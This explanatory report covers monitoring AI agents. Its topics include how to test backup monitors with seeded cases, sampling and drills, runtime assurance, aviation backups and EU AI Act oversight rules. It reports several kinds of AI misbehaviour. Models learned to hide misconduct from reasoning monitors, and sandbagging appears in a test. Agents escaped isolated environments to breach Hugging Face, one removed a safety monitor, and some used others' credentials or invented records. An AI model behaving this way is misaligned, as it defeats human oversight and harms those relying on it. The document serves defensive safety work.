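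If a model earns less reward when a monitor finds misconduct in its reasoning, it may learn to hide the misconduct instead of stopping, as OpenAI observed in earlier research. OpenAI therefore keeps training examples that trigger a monitor and leaves their reward unchanged. According to Diario TI, the company also says that advanced models, including Astra, have gained more control over what their reasoning reveals.

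This kind of decline affects every monitor that reads the agents' reasoning, so a second such monitor may be little help as a backup. A check on the bank's list of payments would work just as well if the agents stopped explaining themselves.

### Why rare use hides a decline

A backup monitor that runs only during outages checks very few harmful actions, so staff have little chance to see whether it misses any. The payment service has six one-hour outages a year, which together contain about 0.36 harmful actions, so its backup would take more than 50 years to encounter 20. Even if staff recorded every verdict, the agents' model would have changed many times before they had enough cases to judge the backup.

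Serious cases are also scarce for monitors in constant use. IT Brief UK, a technology news site, reports on the monitor OpenAI was using on its internal coding agents in March 2026. The monitor rated no real conversations at the highest severity level, which covers behaviour such as coherent scheming. It rated about 1,000 conversations as moderate, many of them from tests by OpenAI staff. The lack of highest-severity cases might mean that no such behaviour occurred, or that the monitor missed it.

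OpenAI had one independent check on its monitor. Employees also reported suspicious interactions, and the monitor had flagged every one of them. How reassuring this is depends on the number of reports. If there were only ten, a monitor that missed a quarter of such cases would still have had about a 6% chance of catching them all. Employees also tend to notice conspicuous behaviour, which is probably easier for a monitor to catch.

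A shortage of cases can even make monitorability appear to decline. In a test of *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately underperforms, monitorability seemed to fall late in a training run. Guan and colleagues found that the model had mostly stopped sandbagging by then. Many of the remaining wrong answers were ordinary mistakes, so there was no sandbagging in them for the monitor to detect. By chance, these mistakes were more common in one set of runs than in the other.

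The researchers had used the same data to choose which problems to count and to calculate the score. They now use 60% of the runs to decide whether a problem shows a real effect and the other 40% to calculate the score. After this change, too few problems remained late in the training run to justify a score. They withhold a result if fewer than 10% of the problems in an intervention test show an effect, or if another kind of test has fewer than three positive cases. The payment service could adopt a similar rule and record "too few cases" for its backup instead of "no misses".

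### What seeded cases can prove

Seeded cases, which are planted deliberately to test the monitor, make up for the shortage of real failures. If a monitor misses a share m of cases, its chance of catching all n of them is (1 − m)^n. At a miss rate of 1%, the chance of catching 300 in a row is just under 5%. So if a monitor catches all 300, we can say with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below about 1%.

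| Seeded cases, all caught | Miss rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

One miss in the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%. The result applies only to the kinds of cases in the set. If all 300 are variations on a changed bank account, they don't test whether the monitor catches invoices for work that nobody did.

At 20 cases a week, the service needs 15 weeks to collect 300 results. If it replaces the agents' model in the tenth week, the first 200 results measure the monitor's performance on agents that no longer exist. But an automated monitor can read 300 cases in minutes and doesn't lose concentration, so staff can run the whole set whenever they change the agents, the monitor's model or its instructions. Smaller weekly checks then serve mainly to catch the effects of changes that nobody noticed or thought important.

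The test cases also go out of date. A fraud that staff copied from an old agent's records reflects that agent's style of reasoning, and a monitor may still detect it long after it has stopped detecting new agents' frauds. Staff therefore need to produce some of the cases with the current model.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a method that might help with this, though OpenAI uses it to compare models' behaviour. Different models continue the same real conversations from the same point, while another model imitates the tools' responses. The payment service could have its new agents continue conversations that had led to harmful actions, and add their versions to its set. The imitation is imperfect, and an agent may behave differently if inconsistent responses reveal that the situation isn't real. OpenAI points out that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of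 models may look artificial to the next.

### A weekly check

Suppose the payment service's monitor normally catches 95% of seeded cases. It catches slightly fewer real harmful actions, 90%, because invented frauds tend to be more obvious. Each week, staff insert 20 cases and investigate if the monitor misses at least four. At its normal rate, the monitor misses one on average and has a 1.6% chance of missing four or more, so staff would have a false alarm about once in 14 months. If its detection rate for seeded cases falls to 80%, the chance of an alarm is 59% in the first week, 83% within two weeks and 93% within three.

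| Weekly check | False alarms, in share of weeks | Chance of catching a fall to 90% in a week | Chance of catching a fall to 80% in a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cases, alarm at three misses | 7.5% | 32% | 79% |
| 20 cases, alarm at four misses | 1.6% | 13% | 59% |
| 20 cases, alarm at five misses | 0.3% | 4% | 37% |
| 80 cases, alarm at nine misses | 1.8% | 41% | 99% |

Changing the alarm level only trades missed declines for false alarms. Using more cases improves the check itself, and running them on an automated monitor takes little effort. Writing them takes much more, because staff can't keep using the same 80. If developers adjust the monitor until it passes a particular set, its score on that set no longer measures how it handles other cases.

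After an alarm, staff can run another 20 cases the same day. A healthy monitor would miss at least four cases in each set only about once in 4,000 weeks, so a second alarm leaves little doubt that the monitor has degraded.

A fall from 95% to 90% is hard to detect with 20 cases, although it doubles the number of misses. The service could combine four weeks' results to get the same 80 cases, but it would then take longer to notice a sudden decline.

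Staff have to start an idle backup monitor to check it. This takes more effort, but it also shows whether the backup starts, so one exercise can test the backup's judgment and form part of the regular proof test. The test cases should reach the backup by the same route as real actions, so that the exercise also tests the log.

### Sampling what the monitor passed

Seeded cases contain only behaviour that somebody thought of. To find anything else, staff have to look at real actions that the monitor passed.

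OpenAI's random 5% sample of the traffic that its Layer 0 probes don't flag serves this purpose. The company sends the sample on to the model in Layer 1 because it is still assessing whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misconduct. If the probes miss a behaviour every time, the chance that Layer 1 receives at least one example after n occurrences is:

chance of at least one = 1 − 0.95ⁿ

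Layer 1 must then recognise the examples it receives. The last two columns show the chance that it recognises at least one if it recognises 90% or 30% of such examples on average.

| Occurrences | Layer 1 receives at least one | Recognises one, at 90% | Recognises one, at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 4.5% | 1.5% |
| 20 | 64% | 60% | 26% |
| 60 | 95% | 94% | 60% |
| 200 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 95% |

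The sample is useful for learning about repeated behaviour, but it will usually miss something that happens only once. If an agent could steal the company's keys with a single success, the sample would have a 5% chance of including it. The calculation also assumes that OpenAI samples each occurrence separately. If it samples whole conversations, and an agent repeats the behaviour 20 times in one conversation, the chance of seeing it is still 5%.

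Layer 1 reads the agents' reasoning, so this check also weakens when monitorability falls. The 30% column might describe an agent that does something forbidden without writing about it and whose actions look ordinary.

At the payment service, 5% of the unflagged traffic is nearly 5,000 actions a week. A person who spent 30 seconds on each would need 41 hours, so another model would have to do most of the reading. The monitor misses about one harmful action a week, and the sample would include a missed action only about every 20 weeks. Even if the monitor stopped catching anything, the sample would include a harmful action only every two weeks on average. The weekly seeded cases would reveal a failure that large on their first run. The sample is therefore a slow way to measure the miss rate, but it might contain a kind of fraud nobody had thought to seed.

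The service could also sample some traffic more heavily. Suppose half of the missed frauds are among payments to new recipients, which make up a tenth of the traffic. If the service samples 25% of those payments and 2.8% of everything else, it reads the same number of actions and finds nearly three times as many frauds. But it would be slower to discover a new type of fraud that involved only familiar recipients, so it shouldn't stop sampling other payments entirely.

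### Replaying the July breach

In October 2026, OpenAI reported that it had also tested its expanded system on the recorded behaviour of the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July. In this test, the new monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their isolated environment and more than 30 hours before they had breached Hugging Face. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* quotes the company as saying it believes responders would have had time to interrupt the agents.

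These times don't quite match OpenAI's technical report, in which 88 hours pass between the agents regaining internet access and first executing code at Hugging Face. The replay's figure may be measured from a later event, or "more than 30 hours" may be a cautious minimum. Either way, the alert would have come over a week before the one that led OpenAI to stop the agents.

But the replay isn't an independent test. OpenAI expanded the system after this incident, when it knew in detail what the agents had done, and it uses recorded incidents to evaluate and improve its monitors. Diario TI adds that the company did the reconstruction itself and that nobody has published an independent validation. A good result was therefore likely, whether or not OpenAI had adjusted the monitors on these particular records. The result is fair evidence that the company has dealt with a known weakness, but much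 weaker evidence of how the monitors would perform in an incident that unfolds differently.

The replay also leaves out the main reason the monitors didn't raise an alarm in July, which is that OpenAI wasn't running them on those evaluations. Somebody attaches the monitor by hand for a replay, so the result doesn't show whether OpenAI's procedures would ensure that it's attached to the next unusual workload.

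An alert also doesn't stop an evaluation by itself, and staff might have let this one continue, as they did after the June alert. The published result doesn't include a count of false alarms. A monitor that flagged every agent would also have caught this incident, so it matters how often the same settings would page staff during an ordinary week.

The monitors flagged the September incident within 15 minutes during a live training run. It is a single case, but it is better evidence in one respect, because nobody had prepared the monitors for those events.

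OpenAI could make its replays more informative by setting some incidents aside while it adjusts the monitors, then testing the monitors on those incidents. It could also have newer agents attempt the same break-in within a closed copy of the systems. Agents with less readable reasoning might take the same steps but give the monitors less evidence.

### Live drills and outside review

A *live drill* tests the response as well as the monitor. Staff at the payment service could have an agent attempt to send dummy money to a false account, at a time the on-call engineer doesn't know about. The drill succeeds only if the monitor is attached, detects the attempt and alerts the engineer, and the engineer stops the payment in time. Drills can't measure a miss rate precisely. After 12 successful monthly drills, the service could be 95% confident only that the whole chain fails less than about 22%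 of the time.

| Method | What it can reveal | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded cases | A fall in the detection of known kinds of behaviour | Unfamiliar behaviour and slow responses by staff |
| Replays | Whether the monitor would now catch a past incident, and how soon | Incidents that differ from it, and workloads with no monitor |
| Live drills | Breaks anywhere between the agent's action and the response | Small declines, because drills are few |
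| Outside review | Mistaken assumptions in the design, and gaps in coverage | Changes after the review, and anything reviewers can't inspect |

Staff who design a drill usually choose misconduct that they already know about. OpenAI tries to find other kinds with auditor agents, which look for ways to make a model misbehave and adapt each attempt to the model's last response. These agents have caused models to use other people's credentials and to invent replacement records without telling the user. Once an auditor has produced such behaviour, OpenAI can test whether its safeguards would detect and contain it.

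Agents may also behave differently if they recognise a drill. OpenAI studied models that often reason about how they will be graded and found, perhaps surprisingly, that they respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. This mainly affects what a drill shows about the agent, but a drill can also make the monitor look better than it is if the agent writes that it thinks it is being tested.

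An outside reviewer can question assumptions that the company's own staff share. METR and Redwood Research found several faults in OpenAI's monitoring system as it stood before the company expanded it. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each organisation sent one researcher, with access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. A company's own seeded cases might never have exposed faults that the researchers could find by reading the code.

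The review took place from 21 July to 11 August, while OpenAI was already changing the system, and the public summary appeared on 22 October. OpenAI received 61 pages, while the public received a broad outline from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. The reviewers had not verified OpenAI's repairs. METR first said in its notice that OpenAI had fixed all the vulnerabilities, but corrected this on 29 October. Diario TI reports that one repair was still in progress. A reviewer who repeats the original attack after a repair provides much better evidence of whether the repair worked than a company's statement that it has fixed the fault.

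Longer reviews have since begun. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, as thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of them, Apollo Research, is to have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. Their work will include assessing whether a monitor could detect the reasoning behind an attempt to subvert OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo's findings on detectability will apply most directly to the selected models and training checkpoints it can access, so OpenAI would need to repeat the tests on later models.

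## Choosing an arrangement

A company that wants a backup monitor has to estimate how fast harm could come, then decide what happens when no monitor responds, how independent the backup should be, how staff will test it, and who may stop the system. It helps to work in this order because the early decisions rule out some later options.

### Five decisions

How quickly a failure can cause harm determines whether a person can be the backup. The company should compare the fastest realistic harm with the slowest realistic response. An on-call engineer may be quick enough for payments held for an hour before they are sent, but not for payments sent instantly.

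The company should then decide whether actions wait or go ahead when no monitor responds. If they can wait safely, an outage only delays them, and a backup monitor for outages may not be worth having.

How independent the backup must be depends on what it is for. Separate hosting and keys help against outages. To catch what the primary monitor misses, the backup has to run all the time and should preferably use different evidence from the primary, such as the bank's list of payments.

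It is best to plan the tests before building the backup. If the backup can block a dummy payment without interrupting real ones, staff can test it every day. If testing requires switching off the primary monitor for an hour, they will probably keep putting it off. The plan should also list the faults the regular test would miss.

Finally, the company should name the people and programs that may stop the agents at any hour without asking anyone. In June, OpenAI's responders correctly traced an alert to an evaluation, but nobody stopped the evaluation. The company should also give someone authority over the restart, ideally a person whose own work isn't waiting for it.

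Three invented systems show how much the answers can differ:

| Decision | Payments that leave after an hour | Instant payments | An agent that controls a hospital's ventilation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to harm | An hour | Seconds | Minutes |
| No monitor answers | Hold payments | Hold payments | Switch to fixed settings |
| Independent element | The bank's list of pending payments | A rule based on earlier invoices | A simple controller with its own sensors |
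| Test | Cancel a dummy payment | Block a dummy payment | Run on the fixed settings for an hour |
| Who may stop the agent | The on-call engineer | The monitor | The simple controller or hospital staff |

### The full calculation

The payment service's primary monitor goes down six times a year. Suppose that a share s of these outages also disables the backup, and that in the rest the backup fails with probability p. Then:

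uncovered outages per year = 6 × (s + (1 − s) × p)

Each outage lasts an hour, in which the agents attempt about 600 actions. On average, 0.06 of these are harmful.

| Arrangement | Uncovered outages a year | Harmful actions a year with no monitor, if the service fails open | Actions delayed a year, if it fails closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backup | 6 | 0.36 | 3,600 |
| Backup never tested in three years | 3.0 | 0.18 | 1,800 |
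| Four-weekly tests that cover 80% of faults, with a full yearly check | 0.41 | 0.024 | 240 |
| Complete four-weekly tests | 0.12 | 0.007 | 70 |
| Complete four-weekly tests, but one outage in ten also disables the backup | 0.71 | 0.042 | 420 |

A backup monitor that is never tested only halves the number of uncovered outages. Testing it regularly, even imperfectly, reduces the number by a further factor of seven.

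Once staff test the backup properly, shared causes account for 0.6 of the 0.71 uncovered outages, so testing every week would reduce the total only to 0.63. If the company instead moved the backup to separate hosting, and only one outage in 100 then affected both monitors, the total would fall to 0.18.

Shared causes also make the result less sensitive to the backup's failure rate, which is largely a guess. If the backup failed five times as often as assumed, the total would rise from 0.71 to 1.1. If one outage in five disabled both monitors, instead of one in ten, it would rise to 1.3. The company should therefore put more effort into finding out what its monitors share than into refining its estimate of the backup's failure rate.

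### What failing closed changes

If the service fails closed, its agents stop during any outage the backup doesn't cover, so no harmful action goes through. A working backup lets slightly more harm through, about one harmful action in 30 years, because the agents keep working and the backup misses 10% of their harmful actions. In a service that fails closed, a backup for outages therefore protects customers from delay but doesn't improve safety.

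The company can then compare the cost of the backup with the cost of the delays it would prevent. Suppose again that a delayed action costs ten cents and the backup costs $100 an hour to run. With one outage in ten affecting both monitors, the backup would prevent about $315 worth of delays a year, while running it during outages and for 13 one-hour tests would cost about $1,800. On these figures, the company should do without the backup and let payments wait. The answer would change if an outage could make customers miss a payroll deadline, since that would cost far more than ten cents a payment.

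Failing closed also exposes a broken backup, because people complain when the service stops. Even with no scheduled tests, the service would then have about 0.5 stoppages a year, instead of the 3.0 uncovered outages in the table.

None of this helps with the 52 harmful actions a year that the primary monitor misses while it is running. Running a second language-model monitor all year would cost $876,000 and catch about 23 of them, or $37,000 for each one caught. For the invented service, it would be better to start with a cheap rule that compares bank details with earlier invoices.

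### When a sudden stop is dangerous

A sudden stop is dangerous when the system is moving, as with Waymo's cars at dark traffic lights, or when the agent's work protects someone, as in the hospital.

It can also be dangerous to stop an agent halfway through a change. If an agent is moving customer records to a new database and deletes each old record before writing the new one, stopping it between the two steps loses a record. Stopping an agent while it is replacing a system's access controls could leave the system with none.

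Designers can make such stops safer by making the agent's changes reversible. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) describes ARGUS, a program that enforces safety duties while an agent recovers from a failed tool. Before the agent changes a file, ARGUS checks that a separate, identical copy exists, even if the agent has already run a backup command. That copy would also let staff undo the agent's changes to the file after an emergency stop. Designers can also let the agent finish its current step before stopping, provided that the step is short and isn't itself the problem.

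### Aviation's backup to the AI component

When stopping is unsafe, something else has to take over the work. In aviation, a backup usually replaces the component that flies or navigates, whereas the backup monitors discussed so far replace or supplement a check on the component doing the work.

Aviation engineers assign software and equipment a *development assurance level*, from A for the most critical functions to E for the least. Higher levels require more rigorous development. In *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) explain that existing guidance lets engineers build a primary system to level A and its backup to level C if the two are sufficiently independent. For an AI component, they suggest reversing this, with the AI at level C and a conventional backup at level A.

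Engineers have no generally accepted way to determine how often a machine-learning component fails, or to show that it meets the highest level of assurance. Both are much easier for a simpler backup program, although the backup may offer only a reduced, "limp home" service. How much that matters depends on how often the AI fails, since an aircraft that relied on its backup every day would need a more capable one.

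This arrangement protects against the loss of a function, but it is weaker against wrong output because, in the basic design, the primary has to detect its own failure and hand over to the backup. Fenn and colleagues found little evidence that AI components can do this, and a component that confidently gives a wrong answer may not detect the failure.

Careful development reduces design faults in the backup, but staff still have to test it for latent failures.

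### Runtime assurance

*Runtime assurance* adds a separate monitor that decides when the backup should take over. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) recounts that the instructor radioed three times from another aircraft for the student to recover. At about the time of the third call, an automatic system rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

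The instructor noticed the problem in time but could not control the student's aircraft, and the student, who could have, was unconscious. The automatic system succeeded because it could both detect the danger and act on it.

Such a system has a complex *primary controller*, which may be a person or an AI, a monitor, and a simple *backup controller*. The monitor lets the primary's commands through unless one would lead to danger, in which case it hands control to the backup or, in some designs, makes the smallest change to the command that avoids the danger. The best-known version is the *Simplex architecture*, in which a switch hands control to a simple, verified controller. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) explains that a second copy of the complex controller wouldn't be enough because learned components often share design faults.

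The monitor has to act before the system breaks a safety rule. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish states that obey the rules now from states in which the system can keep obeying them. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour hasn't hit anything yet, but it can no longer avoid the wall.

A car travelling at speed v that can reduce its speed by a every second needs v/a seconds to stop. Its average speed while braking is v/2, so:

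stopping distance = v²/2a

The car needs 25 metres to stop from 20 metres per second if its brakes slow it by 8 metres per second every second. If the monitor and brakes take half a second to respond, the car travels another 10 metres before it starts to slow, so the monitor must start responding at least 35 metres from the wall.

Pending payments have a similar limit. In the earlier example, where the bank sends each payment after an hour, up to 27 minutes could pass before the engineer starts to cancel payments. Each cancellation takes five minutes, so after the longest delay the engineer has time for only six. If an agent submits seven harmful payments at once, the bank will then send one of them, even though all seven were still pending when the engineer started. A command that cancels all of an agent's pending payments together would solve this.

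The backup also needs a safe state to put the system in. A car can stop, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep flying, so its backup may steer it into a circle it can safely repeat. Designers must also decide when the primary gets control back. Some systems return it as soon as the danger has passed, while others wait for a specified release condition. For an AI agent, it seems wiser to wait for staff approval, because an agent that has just tried one harmful action may try another.

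With runtime assurance, engineers can change the primary without verifying the monitor and backup again. This would help a company that replaces its agents' model several times a year, since a rule about bank accounts works the same way whichever model proposes the payment. However, Hobbs and colleagues stress that engineers still need some confidence in the primary.

The usual design also requires engineers to verify the backup controller in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace this verification, so the backup can also be a neural network. Safety then depends on the checks correctly predicting where each command would lead.

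Fenn and colleagues see compelling evidence that runtime assurance works in aviation, but they are less sure about using it with AI. If the monitor and backup have to meet level A, current aviation practice sets three conditions. The AI component itself must reach at least level C, the monitor must detect every kind of failure under all operating conditions, and no failure of the AI may disable the monitor. They think engineers could meet the last condition by isolating the monitor, but doubt whether the other two are feasible.

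Even isolating a monitor is harder when the system it watches is an AI agent, as OpenAI found in October when one of its agents removed a safety monitor. Control Room is closer to the aviation design because its check is outside the research code that agents edit.

### Whether open-ended work has a simple backup

A flight controller has a small set of commands, and engineers know in advance what recovery involves. An AI agent might write software and negotiate with a supplier on the same day, and no simple program can take over either job.

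In a narrow field, a conventional program may be able to take over from an AI system when necessary. *GURU* (2026) applies the Simplex design to AI agents that do engineering work. The agents propose answers, a set of rules checks them, and validated conventional software takes over if needed. This is possible because engineers already had reliable software for tasks such as calculating an orbit.

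For most other work, the only simple fallback is to refuse an action. *Soteria* (2026) describes a monitor that checks each tool call against written rules and blocks any that would break them. But *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) points out that a filter blocks only the violations its model of the system can predict.

Blocking an unsafe action doesn't ensure that the agent completes its task. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah and Sah, 2026) tested agents on simulated airline and retail customer service. The safety layer intercepted up to 94% of actions that broke the rules, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and successfully. After a block, they recovered at best 21% of the time, and almost never in complex retail tasks. The study used two fairly small models, so stronger agents might recover more often. Soteria is designed to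 help agents recover by showing them which steps of their plan remain after a block.

The result is also less discouraging for safety than for usefulness, because an agent that gives up after a block has failed the customer but may have done no harm. Blocking doesn't always reduce success, either. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that small checks on an agent's proposed actions and the state of a database improved both safety and task completion. The checks blocked actions that would have silently corrupted the data.

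A simple backup seems possible for a particular harm if a program can recognise the harm from the proposed action and there is a safe way to refuse or undo that action.

| Possible harm | Simple check | Safe response |
|---|---|---|
| Payment to the wrong account | Compare the account number with earlier invoices | Hold the payment |
| Deleting customer records | Confirm that a separate copy exists | Refuse, or restore the copy |
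| Contacting an outside computer | Compare the address with a list of permitted ones | Refuse the connection |
| Writing code with a hidden weakness | None that would catch most weaknesses | Keep using the old code until somebody reviews the new code |

Hidden weaknesses in code are the hardest case because the harmful action looks like the agent's normal work. Keeping the old code is safe enough, but only another language model or a human reviewer can judge when to do so, and each has its own weaknesses.

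Even formal guarantees depend on a safe response. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) proposes mathematical safety certificates that apply whichever model controls the agent. Its method assumes that the system has a safe stopped state and stays there once it enters it. This assumption is reasonable when stopping means holding a payment, but not when it means interrupting an agent halfway through moving a database, unless designers have made that interruption safe.

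### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act has rules on human oversight and backups for *high-risk* AI systems. These include systems for recruitment, credit assessment and critical infrastructure, and AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. An agent that only pays invoices probably falls outside these categories.

Article 14 covers human oversight. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, a provider must supply a high-risk system in a form that lets people oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

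- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse that output
- interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

Cutting the power doesn't always meet the requirement for a safe state, so a provider has to work out what a safe stop would be for its system.

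The rule on automation bias is weaker. It requires that people be able to stay aware of the tendency, but the flight-crew experiment suggested that this awareness may not protect them much. For some remote biometric identification systems, the Act also requires at least two competent people to separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and border control.

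The European Commission's *Article 15*, which covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Providers may achieve this through technical redundancy, "which may include backup or fail-safe plans", so the article permits a backup but doesn't require one.

Neither article specifies how often to test a backup, how many of its possible faults a test should reveal, how independent it must be from the main system, or what probability of failure on demand is acceptable. Article 15 requires consistent performance throughout a system's life, which a regulator might read as a duty to keep a backup working. By comparison, the US rule on latent failures in aircraft covers both inspections and a numerical limit.

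Other parts of the Act may fill some of this gap. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that separate articles cover risk management and record keeping. The amending law published by the Council of the EU (2026) also requires the Commission to publish guidance, including a voluntary template, on plans for monitoring systems after they reach the market. The guidance is due by 2 September 2027.

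That law also postponed the requirements for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a law firm's note from December, gives the same dates. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the dates are fixed, so they won't move automatically if technical standards are late. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally covered only if their design later changes significantly, though separate rules apply to systems for public authorities.

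The technical standards could eventually specify how to test a backup. A provider that follows the EU's official standards is presumed to comply with the corresponding requirements. However, the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only the standard on quality management had appeared and that the others for high-risk systems were still in development. For now, a provider that wants a reliable backup has to choose its own test interval, coverage and limit on failures.
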